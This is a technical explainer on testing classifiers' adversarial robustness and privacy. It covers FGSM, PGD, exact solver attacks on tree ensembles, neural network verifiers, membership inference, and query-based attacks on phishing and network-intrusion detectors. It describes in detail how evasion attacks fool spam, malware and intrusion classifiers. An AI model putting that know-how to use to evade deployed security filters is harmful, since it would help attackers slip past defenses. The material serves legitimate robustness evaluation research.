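# Carrying robustness and privacy tests from shallow classifiers to deep neural networks

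## What a robustness or privacy test consists of

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as emails, network connections or photographs, into a fixed set of classes, using a rule that a learning algorithm has fitted to labelled examples. An ordinary test measures how often the classifier is right on examples it was not trained on. A robustness test measures how often it stays right when someone alters the input to make it go wrong. A privacy test measures how much the trained classifier reveals about the records in its training set. In both robustness and privacy tests, the tester acts as the attacker and reports how well the attack worked.

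Random trials are a poor substitute for an attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion times. A directed search can find such a rare failure, but the result then depends on the quality of the search as well as on the classifier, and a search that works well on one kind of model may work badly on another.

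Research on such attacks is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates the first evasion attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, fooled linear spam filters. An evasion attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong label. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word, so a spammer could start with the words that had the largest weights, misspelling those that suggested spam and adding those that suggested a legitimate message, while keeping the text readable. In 2013 Biggio, Roli and others used gradients to evade support vector machines and neural networks, and in 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too faint to see could fool deep image networks.

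A robustness test has six parts: the model, the data, the attacker's access to the model, the perturbation budget (the largest change to an input that the test allows), the attack settings, and the metric. The question being asked determines all of these except the attack settings. For example, a bank might want to know how often an outsider who sees only the final label could fool its digit reader without changing any pixel by more than a tenth of the brightness range. This question specifies the model, data, access, budget and metric, but not how many steps the attack takes or how long each step is. Those settings are part of how the test measures robustness, and their right values depend on the model, though usually no one has written down how.

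### The models

Logistic regression multiplies each input value by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. It has one layer of weights and a flat boundary between its two classes.

A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or the boosted-tree program XGBoost, sums or averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which compares input values with a series of thresholds. The ensemble's output stays constant until some input value crosses a threshold, and then it jumps.

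Convolutional networks slide small grids of learned weights across an image, using the same weights at every position, and feed the results through more layers of the same kind. A small network for recognizing handwritten digits may have two such layers, while commonly used image networks have dozens.

A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as word fragments, image patches or table columns, and represents each piece as a list of numbers. Each layer in turn updates every piece's numbers using a weighted mixture of the other pieces' numbers. The model computes new weights for each input.

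Shallow classifiers here are models without stacked learned layers, such as logistic regression, support vector machines and tree ensembles. Small neural networks with one or two hidden layers fall between these and deep networks.

### The inputs and the size of a change

A classifier receives every input as a list of numbers, and the length of the list, d, varies greatly. The tables below come from *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026), which tested classifiers for phishing links and network intrusions. The image formats come from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), which attacked convolutional networks on standard image collections.

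| Input | Number of values (d) | √d |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection, NF-ToN-IoT table | 10 | 3.2 |
| Network connection, UNSW-NB15 table | 43 | 6.6 |
| Web address, Phishing URL table | 48 | 6.9 |
| Encrypted connection, HIKARI-2021 table | 83 | 9.1 |
| Handwritten digit, 28×28 grey pixels (MNIST) | 784 | 28 |
| Small colour image, 32×32×3 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 55 |
| Large colour image, 224×224×3 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 388 |

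A tester measures the size of a change with a norm, a rule that reduces a list of changes to a single number. The L0 norm counts the values that changed. L1 adds up the absolute changes. L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary straight-line distance. L∞ is the largest absolute change to any single value. Shifting every pixel of a digit by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L1 of 78.4, an L2 of 2.8 and an L∞ of 0.1, whereas turning one white pixel black gives 1 in all four. The one-pixel change is therefore smaller than the uniform shift under L2 but larger under L∞. The table's square-root column gives the factor that converts a uniform shift from L∞ to L2.

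The perturbation budget, written ε, is an upper limit on the perturbation's size in one of these norms. The appropriate norm depends on the task. Biggio and Roli note that L2 and L∞ budgets on images produce a faint change spread over all the pixels, while L1 produces a few conspicuous specks. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for inputs made of yes-or-no features. For malware, they doubt that the perturbation needs to be small at all, since the attacker needs a program that still does its damage.

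The size of ε can also only be interpreted relative to the scale of the inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used an L∞ budget of 0.25 on images of digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, which is a quarter of the full range. Rajhans and Khawarev used budgets of up to 0.30 on table columns rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so their 0.30 means 0.30 standard deviations and is not directly comparable to the 0.25. In a column that originally held only 0 or 1, a shift of that size also produces a value that no real web address has.

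A perturbation of fixed L∞ size ε can also have a larger effect on a linear model with more inputs, provided that the weights do not shrink to compensate. Goodfellow and colleagues show that if the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε can move its score by εmn.

### The attacker's access

Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its structure and weights. With score-based access, the attacker sees only the output probabilities, and with decision-based access, only the predicted label. "Black-box" covers the last two. Black-box attackers learn about the model by querying it, so these tests also need a query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed. A test must also specify whether the attack is untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where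 only a label chosen in advance counts, which is harder.

A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge. But a particular white-box attack that relies on gradients can do worse than blind guessing with only the model's scores if the model has gradient masking, meaning that its input gradients exist but do not point to its adversarial examples. White-box access also does not guarantee a gradient. Someone with a complete copy of a random forest knows every threshold in it, but the slope of its output is zero almost everywhere. Biggio and Roli mention two ways around this: attacks designed for trees, and gradient attacks on a smooth substitute model, whose results the attacker then tries on the forest.

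### FGSM and PGD

Training a neural network involves computing how its loss L, a measure of how wrong the output is, responds to small changes in the weights θ. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to small changes in the input x. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. It has one entry for each input value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

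The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the L∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update from step t to step t + 1 is

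xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from its starting point back to the limit. The tester chooses α, the number of steps, the loss function and the number of random starting points. None of these appears in the question, and a bad α alone can make the many steps of PGD weaker than the single step of FGSM.

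FGSM is exact for logistic regression, so it needs no tuning. The model's score is w·x + b, and the most damaging change within an L∞ budget of ε moves every input feature by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If an example is still classified correctly after this change, no other change within the budget can cause an error. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose to 99%. The remaining 1% of digits are provably safe at that budget.

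In a deep network the slope changes from place to place, so the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to what happens at distance ε. Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM at the same budget on a maxout network, a type of neural network then in use, with all ten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The network classified the other 10.6% correctly after one step in one direction, but this doesn't show whether it would have done so against a better search.

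### Robust accuracy

The usual metric is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a network classifies 95% of clean images correctly and the attack fools it on 40% of those, its robust accuracy is 95% × 0.6 = 57%. Some testers instead find the smallest change that fools the model on each input and report the average or median size over many inputs.

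Both figures can overstate the model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues say that true robust accuracy, the accuracy under the worst change within the budget, is usually intractable to compute. The attack supplies one candidate for that change, so unless the attack is exact, the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the true accuracy, and the smallest distance found is only an upper bound on the true smallest distance.

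The gap between estimated and true robustness can also change when the model's decisions do not. Dividing all of a network's output scores by a positive constant changes neither its decisions nor its true robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, did this to a published image network and found that PGD's estimate of its robust accuracy changed a great deal, because the loss function that PGD maximises depends on the scale of the scores.

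### Membership inference as a guessing game

The privacy tests considered here do not alter the input, so they have no perturbation budget. The attacker has a complete record and must decide whether it was in the training data, a task called membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) defines this task as the following game.

1. The tester draws a training set from some source of data and trains the model on it.
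2. The tester flips a fair coin. On one side the tester picks a record from the training set, on the other a fresh record from the same source.
3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, can consult the model, and may draw further records from the source.
4. The attacker guesses which side the coin showed.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins the game half the time. The training and non-training records need to come from the same source, because otherwise the attacker could win by telling the sources apart without consulting the model. Versions of the game differ in what the attacker gets. In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), the attacker gets black-box access to the model and a fixed pool of records from which the tester also drew the training set. *SoK* (2022) is a survey that expresses many privacy definitions as games of this kind and credits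 the membership experiment to Yeom and colleagues. In its version, the attacker gets the model itself, the training algorithm and the size of the training set.

Most attacks follow the same outline, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). The attacker computes a score for the record, typically from the model's loss on it, and answers "member" if the score passes a threshold, because models tend to have lower loss on their training data. Early attacks used one threshold for all records. Setting a separate threshold for each record works much better, because some records are easy for any model, even one that didn't train on them. To find out what scores are normal for a record, the tester may train shadow models, some with the record in their training sets and some without. Like α in PGD, the threshold and the shadow models may need to change with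 the model being tested, since a threshold that suits a logistic regression may be useless for a deep network whose losses are on a different scale. The tester must also choose how to score the guesses, because an attack that is right only slightly more than half the time on average may still identify a few members with near certainty.

### What a failed attack is worth

A successful evasion attack produces an altered input that anyone can run through the classifier to confirm the error. An attack can fail either because no such input exists within the budget or because the search was too weak to find it. Similarly, a membership inference attack that reliably does better than chance shows a leak, but one that doesn't may have used a poor score.

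An early mistake of this sort was using an attack on the wrong family of models. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files on a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which scores a file by its closeness to selected training examples and so draws a curved boundary. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this low rate to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack was good enough for linear classifiers but too simple for this one. They are not neutral, since their own group developed the gradient attack that did work. But Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack themselves to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

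Experiments can partly show how much to trust a failed PGD run. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual digits and small colour images, and the losses it reached were tightly bunched, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other attack based on input gradients would do much better, though they grant that isolated worse points may exist. This is decent evidence for trusting PGD on the networks they examined, but it gives no reason to trust PGD on a table of network connections or on a tree ensemble, which has no useful gradient for PGD to follow.

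A tester can also check an attack by running it on a network known to have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) create such a network by retraining only the last layer of the original, so that chosen points at distance ε from a clean image receive a different label from the image itself. They then run the original attack, unchanged, on the altered network. If it finds no adversarial example, its earlier failure on the original network is not evidence that the network is robust. They examined thirteen published defences, and the evaluations of eleven failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

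A model may still be robust even if the attack run on it fails the check. An attack that passes has found examples planted in a modified network, which may be easier to find than natural ones. The check also assumes that the model has a final layer the tester can retrain on the features beneath it. Standard neural networks have one, but a tree ensemble does not, so the tester would have to plant the example in it some other way.

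## Seven classifiers on one digit task: exact attacks and best-effort attacks

A tree ensemble gives PGD no usable gradient, but it has a finite number of thresholds, so a solver can search through those instead. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) built such an attack and used it to compare the robustness of seven classifiers trained for the same task.

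The task was to tell handwritten 2s from handwritten 6s in MNIST, with 11,876 images for training and 1,990 for testing. Each image has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. For the robustness test, Kantchelian and colleagues picked 100 test images that every model classified correctly. With full knowledge of each model, they looked for the smallest change to each image that would change the model's prediction, rather than setting a budget in advance. They measured this change separately in L0, L1, L2 and L∞. The robust accuracy on these images at any budget ε is the share whose smallest change is larger than ε.

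| Model | Settings | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1,000 trees, depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Max-out model | 2 units of 30 linear scores each | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | 3 hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | best effort |
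| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | | 0.25% | best effort |

The penalties in the first two rows discourage large weights during training. The L1 penalty does this by pushing many weights to exactly zero. The max-out model computes thirty linear scores for each of the two digits, keeps each digit's largest score, and picks the digit whose largest score is higher.

Apart from the two linear models, the classifiers are about equally accurate. On 1,990 images, the difference between error rates of 0.20% and 0.25% is one image. Kantchelian and colleagues also tuned the models' settings on the test images, so all the error rates are somewhat too low. They wanted the best model of each type and were not trying to rank the types by accuracy.

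### The exact attack on a linear model

Logistic regression computes a score, w·x + b, and the sign of the score decides the label. To bring an input to the boundary, a change δ has to cancel the score, so w·δ must equal −(w·x + b). The smallest such δ depends on the norm. In L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of w·δ to ‖w‖₂ times the length of δ. In L∞, a change of at most ε per value can move the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Some change reaches each limit, so

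smallest L2 change = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

smallest L∞ change = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

Any slightly larger change in the same direction flips the label.

A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 0.5, 1) a score of 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The L2 length of w is √5.25, or about 2.29, and its absolute weights sum to 3.5. The smallest change that brings the score to 0 is 2/2.29 ≈ 0.87 in L2 and 2/3.5 ≈ 0.57 in L∞. The L2 attack changes each value in proportion to its weight and ends at (0.24, 0.88, 0.81). The L∞ attack changes every value by the same amount and ends at (0.43, 1.07, 0.43).

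The formulas ignore limits on the input values, and 1.07 would not be a valid pixel value. If values must stay between 0 and 1, the second value can rise by only 0.5, and the other two must change more to compensate. The smallest L∞ change is then 0.60. The attack is still exact, but it now takes a short calculation for each image.

The other two norms are just as easy. The smallest L1 change goes entirely into the value with the largest weight, and its size is |w·x + b| divided by that weight. In the example this is 2/2 = 1, which takes the first value from 1 to 0 and is therefore legal. For L0, the attacker works out how far each pixel could move the score within its limits, then changes pixels one at a time, starting with the one that can move it furthest, until the label flips.

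FGSM finds the L∞ attack automatically. For a correct label y of +1 or −1, the loss of logistic regression is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), and its input gradient is −y·w multiplied by a positive number. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so the step is −ε·y·sign(w), which moves the score by the full ε‖w‖₁. In the example, FGSM at ε = 0.5 lowers the score from 2 to 0.25 and the label does not change. At ε = 0.6, the score falls to −0.1 and the label flips. Recomputing the gradient during the attack would not help, because its signs are the same everywhere.

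For this reason, the 99% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues measured on threes and sevens at ε = 0.25 is exact. FGSM loses this guarantee when a linear model has ten classes, because the gradient is a mixture of nine directions, one toward each wrong label, weighted by the probabilities the model gives those labels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that usually no single change aligns with all the classes' weights at once. FGSM at the same budget still gave their ten-class linear model an error rate of 99.9%, but if it had failed on an image, that would not have proved that every attack within the budget would fail. An exact attack would solve a two-class problem for each of the nine wrong labels and take the smallest perturbation.

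### Searching a tree ensemble

A single decision tree is also easy to attack exactly. The attacker lists the leaves that give the other label, computes the input's distance to each leaf's region, and picks the nearest. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so the attacker has to choose a leaf in every tree at once. A boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 has up to 16 leaves per tree and so up to 16¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, although most are impossible because they require, for example, one pixel to be both below 0.2 and above 0.7.

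Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding any input with a positive total score, near or far, is NP-complete. This means a proposed answer is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof turns one of these problems, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The ensemble has one input value per variable, with values above 0.5 counted as true, and one tree per clause. With 13 clauses, each tree outputs 1 if its clause holds and −13 if it does not, so the total is 13 if every clause holds and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any fails. An attacker who could always find an input with a positive total could therefore solve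 any 3-SAT problem.

This result applies to the worst possible ensemble, and the ensembles that ordinary training produces may be much easier to attack. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked those by writing the search as a mixed integer linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints and requires some variables to be 0 or 1. Standard solvers exist for such programs.

Their worked example has a single tree and two input values, x₀ and x₁. The tree first checks whether x₀ < 2. If so, it checks whether x₀ < 1 and outputs −2 if yes (leaf 1) or 1 if no (leaf 2). Otherwise, it checks whether x₁ < 1 and outputs −1 if yes (leaf 3) or 2 if no (leaf 4). The input is (0, 3), which lands in leaf 1, and the attacker wants an output of at least 0.

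Three predicate variables, p₀, p₁ and p₂, record whether the conditions x₀ < 2, x₀ < 1 and x₁ < 1 hold (1) or not (0). Four leaf variables, l₁ to l₄, record which leaf the input reaches. The constraints are:

- p₁ ≤ p₀, because a number below 1 is also below 2.
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1, because the input reaches exactly one leaf.
- l₁ + l₂ = p₀, because leaves 1 and 2 are on the side where x₀ < 2.
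- l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄, which tie each leaf to the second condition on its path.
- −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0, which requires the new label.

For L0, the attacker minimises 1 − p₁ + p₂. This is 0 for the original input, where p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, and it rises by 1 for each of x₀ and x₁ that has to leave its interval. A value of 0 would force the input into leaf 1, whose value of −2 violates the last constraint. A value of 1 is enough, because with p₀ = 1 and p₁ = 0 the input reaches leaf 2 and the total is 1. The attacker therefore raises x₀ from 0 to 1 and leaves x₁ unchanged. This is also the smallest change in the other three norms. An attacker relying on the input gradient would not find it, because the output stays at −2 for every x₀ below 1.

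With many trees, each tree has its own leaf constraints, all trees share the predicate variables, and the last constraint sums the outputs of the whole ensemble. Computing the distance requires no extra search, because the thresholds divide each input value's range into intervals, and the smallest change that moves a value into an interval stops at the interval's nearest edge. The attacker can also add constraints that keep the input valid. For example, if a group of yes-or-no columns encodes one choice, an equation can require that exactly one of them is 1.

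The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the true distance. Then it picks a variable, tries both values, and computes a new bound for each branch. It drops any branch whose bound is no smaller than the distance to the closest successful altered image found so far. When no branches remain, that image is the nearest one that fools the model, up to a numerical tolerance of about 10⁻⁴.

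### The ranking

The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool in all four norms, and tiny L1 or L2 changes were enough. The support vector machine appeared to be the hardest. The neural network and the max-out model were about equally hard to fool, despite their different structures. Logistic regression was clearly easier to fool with the L1 penalty than with the L2 penalty. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to the L1 penalty concentrating large weights on a few pixels. The L1 distance is the score divided by the largest weight, so one large weight reduces it.

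Accuracy did not predict robustness here. The linear models made about six times as many errors as the boosted trees on ordinary images, but fooling the linear models took larger changes than fooling the trees.

The attacks were not equally strong, however. Kantchelian and colleagues could compute exact answers for the linear models, the trees and the max-out model, which can also be written as a mixed integer program. The neural network and the support vector machine have smooth, curved outputs that cannot be written this way, so the researchers attacked them with projected gradient descent in L1, L2 and L∞. In L0, they changed one pixel at a time, trying a grid of values at each step.

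These attacks are not exact, so the distances they find for the neural network and the support vector machine are only upper bounds. Suppose an exact attack on the trees finds a smallest change of 1, and gradient descent on the network finds a change of 3. The trees' true distance is 1, but the network's could be anything up to 3, including less than 1. The result would have been conclusive if the network's upper bound had been below the trees' exact distance.

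Part of the ranking still holds. On these images, the trees were more brittle than the linear models and the max-out model, and the neural network was at most about as robust as the max-out model. The study does not prove that the network was more robust than the trees. It also gives no firm order between the network and the support vector machine, because both of their figures are upper bounds.

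Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to neural networks behaving too much like linear models. Kantchelian and colleagues use the ranking to question this explanation, objecting that boosted trees are extremely nonlinear yet even easier to fool than neural networks. The comparison with neural networks is unproven, but the objection holds without it, because the trees were also easier to fool than the linear models, and both of those results are exact. A model can therefore be very brittle without being close to linear.

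Even so, the network was probably more robust than the trees. Mądry and colleagues' restarts, described earlier, suggest that gradient descent works fairly well on small digit networks. But Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, used a solver that represents the network exactly and found markedly worse cases than PGD did on digits and small colour images, over budgets spanning up to three orders of magnitude. Gradient descent can therefore miss worse cases, though this result doesn't show how much it missed on a different network in 2015.

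The evidence for the support vector machine's first place is weaker. Kantchelian and colleagues note that this result agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues, who had found RBF networks hard to fool. But both groups used gradients and could have run into the same problem. An RBF kernel fades quickly with distance from the training examples, so the gradient can become very small where the input is far from all of them. A better attack later evaded Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector, which was also an RBF support vector machine.

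### The hardened trees

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to make boosted trees harder to fool by training them on altered images. This required a faster attack than the solver, so they used an approximate method that changes one pixel at a time, always choosing the one that helps the attack most. To find that pixel, the method sends a partly specified image down every tree and records which one-pixel changes would reach which leaves.

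Before adding each new tree, they used this method to make a damaging version of every training image, changing at most 28 of its 784 pixels, and added it to the training set under its correct label. After 1,000 rounds, the model had trained on more than 11 million altered images. They had to increase the tree depth from 4 to 6 to keep the error rate acceptable. The final model's test error was 0.20%, which is one fewer misclassified image than the original model.

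The hardened model scored higher than every other model, including the support vector machine, in L0, the norm it was trained against. But it scored significantly lower than the ordinary boosted trees in L1, L2 and L∞. A tester who measured only L0 would have reported a large improvement.

The L0 gain is also less certain than the losses. The exact solver was still searching the hardened model after a day on a six-core machine, so Kantchelian and colleagues gave it the fast method's answer as a starting point and reported the best it found within an hour. The hardened model's distances are therefore upper bounds. In L1, L2 and L∞ these upper bounds were below the original model's exact distances, which proves that robustness fell. In L0 the upper bound was above the original model's exact distance, which could mean that the model had become more robust or only that the search had become harder.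 A branch-and-bound solver that runs out of time still has a proven lower bound on the distance, and a lower bound above the original model's exact distance would have proved that robustness rose.

### Exact answers for neural networks today

Many networks now use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing every unit as on or off makes the network linear, so a solver can branch on the units much as it branches on the thresholds of a tree ensemble. Programs that do this are called verifiers. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no change within the budget flips the label or finds one that does.

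*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The verifier quickly bounds the network's outputs over the whole region that the budget allows. If the bounds are too loose to prove anything, it splits the region or picks a unit that could be either on or off there and treats the two cases separately. It continues until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The number of cases can double with each split, so the search tree grows exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes. Much of the work on verifiers therefore aims to avoid splits.

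An annual competition gives an idea of what these programs can verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on four sets of image classifiers are below. Each case is one image with one region of allowed changes.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
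|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits and small colour images | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Convolutional, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

In the last three rows, the organisers allowed 100 seconds per case. The benchmark's designers had removed the images that a quick bound could settle, so success rates on ordinary test images would be higher. The transformers had the largest share of undecided cases, even though they were by far the smallest networks and the perturbation budget was only one grey level (1/255). They had two or three layers and classified about 60% of clean images correctly, while vision transformers in normal use have tens of millions of parameters. Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU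 because it multiplies values that both depend on the input.

The transformer set excludes every image on which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, could fool the network. α,β-CROWN settled 125 of the remaining cases, and PGD had not missed an adversarial example in any of them. This is encouraging, but any examples PGD did miss are most likely to be among the 75 undecided cases, and few testers run PGD with 1,000 restarts per image.

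Verifiers can be wrong too. One set of 50 cases contained only networks with planted counterexamples, some designed to be hard for PGD to find. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the set, found all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 and wrongly declared another 12 safe. CORA found none and wrongly declared 18 safe. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that fooled a network on one machine but not on another, because of rounding.

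A verifier gives a yes-or-no result for one budget, whereas Kantchelian and colleagues measured the smallest change. A tester can use a verifier to find the smallest change by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, and about ten runs per image would locate an L∞ distance to within a thousandth of the pixel range. Their network had only 150 hidden units, and current verifiers can handle its smooth units as well as ReLUs, so testers should now be able to replace many of its upper bounds with nearly exact distances. The competition included no kernel machines.

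L0 remains harder to verify than the other norms, because the verifier has to cover which pixels change as well as by how much. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels out of 784. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier built for L0, has handled networks of up to thousands of units. It is slow to find counterexamples, so its developers run ordinary attacks first and use the verifier only on the cases those attacks leave unresolved.

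## Tree ensembles on phishing and network traffic data: attacking without gradients

An exact solver needs a complete copy of the tree ensemble and can take hours if the ensemble is large. Testers who lack the copy or the time often use attacks that only query the model. In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarev ran three such attacks on the same random forests and XGBoost models. One XGBoost model looked almost unbreakable under the ZOO attack but very weak under Square Attack.

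The models classified records from the four tables described earlier, one of phishing links and three of network connections. On the Phishing URL and UNSW-NB15 tables, each model had 200 trees, with a maximum depth of 12 in the random forests and 6 in XGBoost. On the other two tables, each had 100 trees, with maximum depths of 8 and 5. The attacks could move every column by up to ε standard deviations, and Rajhans and Khawarev measured accuracy at ten budgets from 0 to 0.30. They condensed the ten results into a Robustness Index (RI), the mean accuracy over the budget range:

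RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, taken from 0 to ε_max

If an attack never succeeds, the RI equals the model's ordinary accuracy. The RI is 0.5 both for a model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and for one that is always right up to ε = 0.15 and always wrong beyond it, so the index does not show where accuracy drops. It depends on the largest budget, ε_max, so only values computed with the same ε_max are comparable.

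| Data | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URL | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing URL | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
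| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

ZOO and Square Attack use the model's output scores, while HopSkipJump uses only its predicted labels. Every RI is an upper bound, so the lowest value in a row is the best estimate, and Square Attack gives the lowest value in all eight rows. Under Square Attack, the random forest appears more robust than XGBoost on three of the four tables, whereas under ZOO alone XGBoost appears more robust on all four.

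### ZOO on a tree with one split

ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation. It estimates the input gradient by making a small change to one input value at a time and seeing how much the loss L changes. For input value j, the estimate is

ĝⱼ = (L(x + h·eⱼ) − L(x)) / h

where h is the probe distance and eⱼ means that only value j changes. One estimate of the whole gradient takes d + 1 queries, one for the unchanged input and one for each of its d values. The version in this study then moves the input along the signs of the estimates, much as FGSM does with a true gradient.

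For example, a tree with a single split might give a record a 0.9 probability of being a phishing link if x is below 0.5, and a 0.2 probability otherwise. A phishing link with x = 0.30 then has a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. With a budget of 0.30, the attacker can move x to any value from 0 to 0.60, and the tree mislabels the link whenever x is 0.5 or more.

With h = 0.01, ZOO compares the losses at 0.31 and 0.30. Both points are in the same leaf, so both losses are 0.105 and the estimated gradient is (0.105 − 0.105)/0.01 = 0. The sign of zero gives no direction, so the input stays where it is, and repeating the query gives the same result. In an ensemble, the estimates for most input values are zero for the same reason, and Rajhans and Khawarev describe the resulting direction as essentially random.

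A longer probe would have worked. With h = 0.25, ZOO tests x = 0.55, where the loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.609. The gradient estimate is then (1.609 − 0.105)/0.25 ≈ 6, and one step of 0.30 in that direction moves x to 0.60 and flips the label. A probe on a tree has to be long enough to cross a threshold, even though shorter probes give more accurate gradients on a smooth network.

This formula also tests only increases. Suppose another tree labels records as phishing when x is above 0.5, and one record has x = 0.51. Lowering x by 0.02 would flip the label, but ZOO tests 0.52 and finds no change.

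### Giving ZOO more queries

To find out whether ZOO had simply run out of queries, Rajhans and Khawarev varied its query budget, first by changing the share of columns it probed from 12% to 100%. On the phishing data, XGBoost's RI stayed at 0.970, while the random forest's fell from 0.957 to 0.926. They then raised the number of steps from 20 to 200. ZOO re-estimated the gradient after each step, using up to about 9,800 queries per input. XGBoost's RI stayed at 0.920, and the random forest's fell from 0.843 to 0.820.

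The result on UNSW-NB15 was less clear. Probing more columns lowered XGBoost's RI from 0.964 to 0.852, so some probes did cross thresholds, but adding steps did not systematically lower it. Square Attack lowered RI much further, to 0.299.

Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's piecewise-constant output. Their ablations show only that more probes of the same length do not help. The researchers neither report nor vary the probe length h, which can determine the result, as the one-split tree shows.

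They attribute ZOO's greater success on random forests to averaging, which they say makes the boundary smoother. But an average of step functions is still a step function. Tree depth may be a better explanation. A tree of depth 12 has up to 4,095 splits, compared with 63 for a tree of depth 6, so a short probe is more likely to cross a threshold in the random forest.

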